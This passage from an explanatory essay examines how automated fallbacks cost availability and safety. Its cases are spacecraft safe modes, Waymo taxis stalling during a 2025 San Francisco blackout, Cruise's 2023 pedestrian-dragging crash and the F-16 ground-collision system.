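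Some of the delay is unrelated to the fault. Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed Mars orbiter that would contact Earth once every three days. If a fault is equally likely at any time, engineers learn of it a day and a half later on average. The simulation also allows 12 hours for restoring normal operations. Adding both delays to the 2.3 days gives about 4.3 days, which lowers availability from 99.1 to 98.3 per cent and almost doubles the lost time. Pujari and colleagues suggest more frequent contact and better fault diagnosis on board. Both would shorten the stops without making the craft slower to protect itself, though more frequent contact requires more antenna time and staff.

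Mission planners can set aside time for these losses. In a million simulated six-year missions, only 0.3 per cent lost more than about 82 to 85 days in total (just under 4 per cent of the mission), depending on the model. *Kepler experienced 'safe mode' event* (2010) reports that the team behind Kepler, another planet-hunting telescope, allowed for up to 12 lost days of science a year, which corresponds to an availability of 96.7 per cent.

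A single serious fault can use up such an allowance many times over. *NASA's Mars MAVEN spacecraft spent 3 months on the brink of disaster* describes a safe mode that began in February 2022, when both units that the orbiter used to control its orientation were failing. Three months is almost as long as 40 average recoveries. The safety mechanism accounts for only part of that time, because the failing hardware would have interrupted the mission anyway. The head of the science team said that they had come close to losing the spacecraft.

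### When the craft cannot make up the lost time

Waiting does more harm if the work has to happen at a particular moment. SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reports that the Jupiter probe Juno went into safe mode twice during its 71st close approach to the planet, and that its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. When the Saturn probe Cassini went into safe mode shortly before a flyby of the moon Titan, JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, did not expect it to be fully working again in time. Losing one flyby would matter less for Cassini, which had 53 more Titan flybys planned, than for a craft that visits its target only once.

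A delay can be even more harmful on the many newer craft that use electric propulsion. Their engines are efficient but weak, so they have to run for weeks or months at a time, and safe mode switches them off. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post based on Imken and colleagues' data, puts the chance of a safe mode within 200 days at 60 per cent. On a one-year flight to Venus with the engine always on, two interruptions are more likely than none. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024), an interruption can end the mission, depending on how much time and fuel remain.

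Trajectory designers therefore calculate a missed thrust recovery margin, which *MASTO* (2026) defines as the longest outage from which a spacecraft can still reach its target. After a longer outage, EF(target) is false even if engineers have restored every function on board. If the margin were 72 hours at some point in the flight, roughly one safe mode in four would outlast it, according to the fitted curves. A model whose steps have no duration cannot represent how a long outage puts the target out of reach.

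### Driverless taxis in a power failure

A spacecraft in safe mode is in nobody's way. A driverless taxi that stops and waits for help may be standing in traffic.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes before the company suspended its service. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

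Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars. On the day of the power failure, so many cars asked at once that their requests backed up.

The availability formula uses a single average recovery time, but here each car's recovery time depended on how many others were waiting. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian news report, says that Waymo relies on about 70 remote assistants. If 1,500 cars had asked for help at once and each assistant had taken two minutes per request, the last car would have waited about 43 minutes for an answer, compared with two minutes on a quiet day.

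Such an event would barely change a car's availability over a year. If each of the 1,500 cars lost three hours that day and no other time all year, its availability would be 99.97 per cent. That figure does not reflect the effect on the patient in the delayed ambulance, though an owner could be content with it.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power failure might have cut the wireless links to the cars, or the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions. He also noticed that some taxis were blocking others. Each car's software may treat the vehicle in front as one that will eventually drive away, much as Masson's model of the airport robot treats a tall obstacle as one that may move. If the vehicle in front is another taxi waiting for help, somebody has to free the cars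 in the right order, and Smith doubts that a system that handles each car separately can do this well.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue for assistance, but the cars will then make more decisions at these junctions without human help. A quick answer from a human assistant can also be unsafe. Blasting News reports that, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, an assistant once told a Waymo taxi to carry on past a school bus that had its warning lights flashing. The monitor therefore has to keep checking a car after an assistant has released it.

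### Blocked roads since the power failure

Smaller incidents have also required help from the emergency services. Blasting News counts at least six times when police or firefighters had to move stuck Waymo taxis. In one case, a fire beside a motorway had slowed traffic, remote assistants could not get the taxi moving, and a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about half an hour after the call. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives and San Francisco officials agreed that the company relied too much on publicly funded emergency crews to remove its vehicles.

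On 4 July 2026, more Waymo taxis got stuck in San Francisco in the traffic after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* blames traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, so this was not simply a case of a safety system stopping the cars. Some stood for so long that their batteries ran out and they could not drive on, so tow trucks had to remove them.

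Regulators have begun to treat the blocked roads as a safety problem. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new Texas regulations that will require operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that the federal road safety regulator found a "pattern" of interference with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers.

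In the standard classification of driverless vehicles, a level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. If a car merely pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he would classify it as level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over. His argument is persuasive because the safety formula AG(¬cata) depends on which states the designer calls catastrophic. If these include only collisions, a taxi that stops in front of a fire station still satisfies the formula.

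### When stopping or pulling over injures someone

The fallback action can also cause an injury directly. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month, explaining that its software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was.

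Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, and it would have kept many of Waymo's stalled taxis out of the way of ambulances. Cruise's car, however, should have stayed still. A robot arm that has pinned someone against an object, as happened in most of the accidents that Malm and colleagues analysed, has to back away or let somebody push it off rather than stay still. Retreating also worked better than holding still in the battery tests.

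No single fallback action suits all these cases, and a monitor that detects only that a collision has happened cannot distinguish them. In an invented example, a person ends up under the car in 1 of 1,000 collisions, and a car that stays in its lane causes a second crash in 3 of 1,000. Over 1,000 collisions, a car that always pulled over would drag one person, while one that always stayed would cause three further crashes. A sensor that detects nine out of ten people under the car would cut the expected number of people dragged to about 0.1, if the car pulled over unless the sensor detected someone. But if the sensor also gave a false alarm in one collision out of ten, the car would stay in its lane about 100 times when it could have pulled over, which would add 0.3 crashes. Real figures would be hard to obtain because collisions with a person under the car are rare, and a designer who had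 never thought of the case would have chosen to pull over every time.

### An aircraft system that returns control at once

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, for example after blacking out from the forces in a tight turn, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, so the recovery time is very short.

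The developers of this collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They ranked not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions because fighter pilots have to fly low and may switch off a device that keeps interfering. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment at which it can prevent a crash, as the least restrictive monitor does in theory. If it took over for 5 seconds once every 50 flying hours, the pilot would have control for 99.997 per cent of the flying time.

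A robot's designers cannot simply copy the aircraft system. The ground does not move, and there is nearly always free space above an aircraft, so one manoeuvre works in almost every emergency, but a driverless taxi at a junction has no direction that is reliably free. The aircraft system also supports a trained pilot, who has usually made a single mistake or briefly lost consciousness and can decide what to do after recovering. A robot's faulty main controller might steer towards the same danger as soon as it regained control.

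### Stops without a denominator

An outsider would need the hours driven, the number of stops and the length of each stop to calculate the availability of Waymo's taxis. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to reveal how long its disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or how many remote assistants it has per vehicle. The closest substitute for hours driven is the number of rides. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. If the number of blocked roads doubled while the number of rides tripled, the news would report twice as many blockages even though the rate per ride fell by a third.

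Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power failure, but it does not say at how many they got stuck. Sources also differ on how many taxis got stuck after the July fireworks. SlashGear reports around a dozen, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* gives "dozens".

News outlets usually cover a driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance but not one that holds up a few cars for two minutes, so news reports exaggerate how serious a typical stop is and understate how often cars stop. Companies have an interest in leaving out the worst cases. In 2024, Cruise admitted that its report to federal regulators on the 2023 accident had omitted that its car dragged a pedestrian.

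The spacecraft data are better, because engineers log every safe mode and know how long each craft has been flying. But Pujari and colleagues had no recovery times for some events and found others poorly documented or partly subjective. They also treat every interval between safe modes as complete, although a craft still in flight is partway through one. This tends to make the average interval too short, so craft may stop less often than once in 245 days.

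Hardly any of these records show what would have happened without the stop. The F-16's records are an exception, because after an automatic pull-up investigators can calculate from the recorded flight path when the aircraft would have hit the ground. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Two satellites offer a rougher comparison. In January 2026, the space telescope TESS slowly drained its batteries because its solar panels were not facing the Sun properly. It then entered safe mode and was observing again three days later. A month later, one of the European Proba-3 mission's two satellites lost control of its orientation, and the fault kept it from entering safe mode. NDTV's *Europe's Sun-Observation Satellite Loses Contact With Ground Control* reports that its panels turned away from the Sun, its battery drained and the operators lost contact. The two faults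 were different, so the comparison does not prove that safe mode saved TESS.

There is not even a comparison of this kind for a taxi that stops at a dark junction. Researchers who test a filter on simulated traffic can rerun every case without the filter. A taxi company could record the scene before each stop and simulate what would have happened if the taxi had driven on, but it would have to guess how the other drivers would have behaved. The estimated number of accidents prevented would depend largely on that guess.
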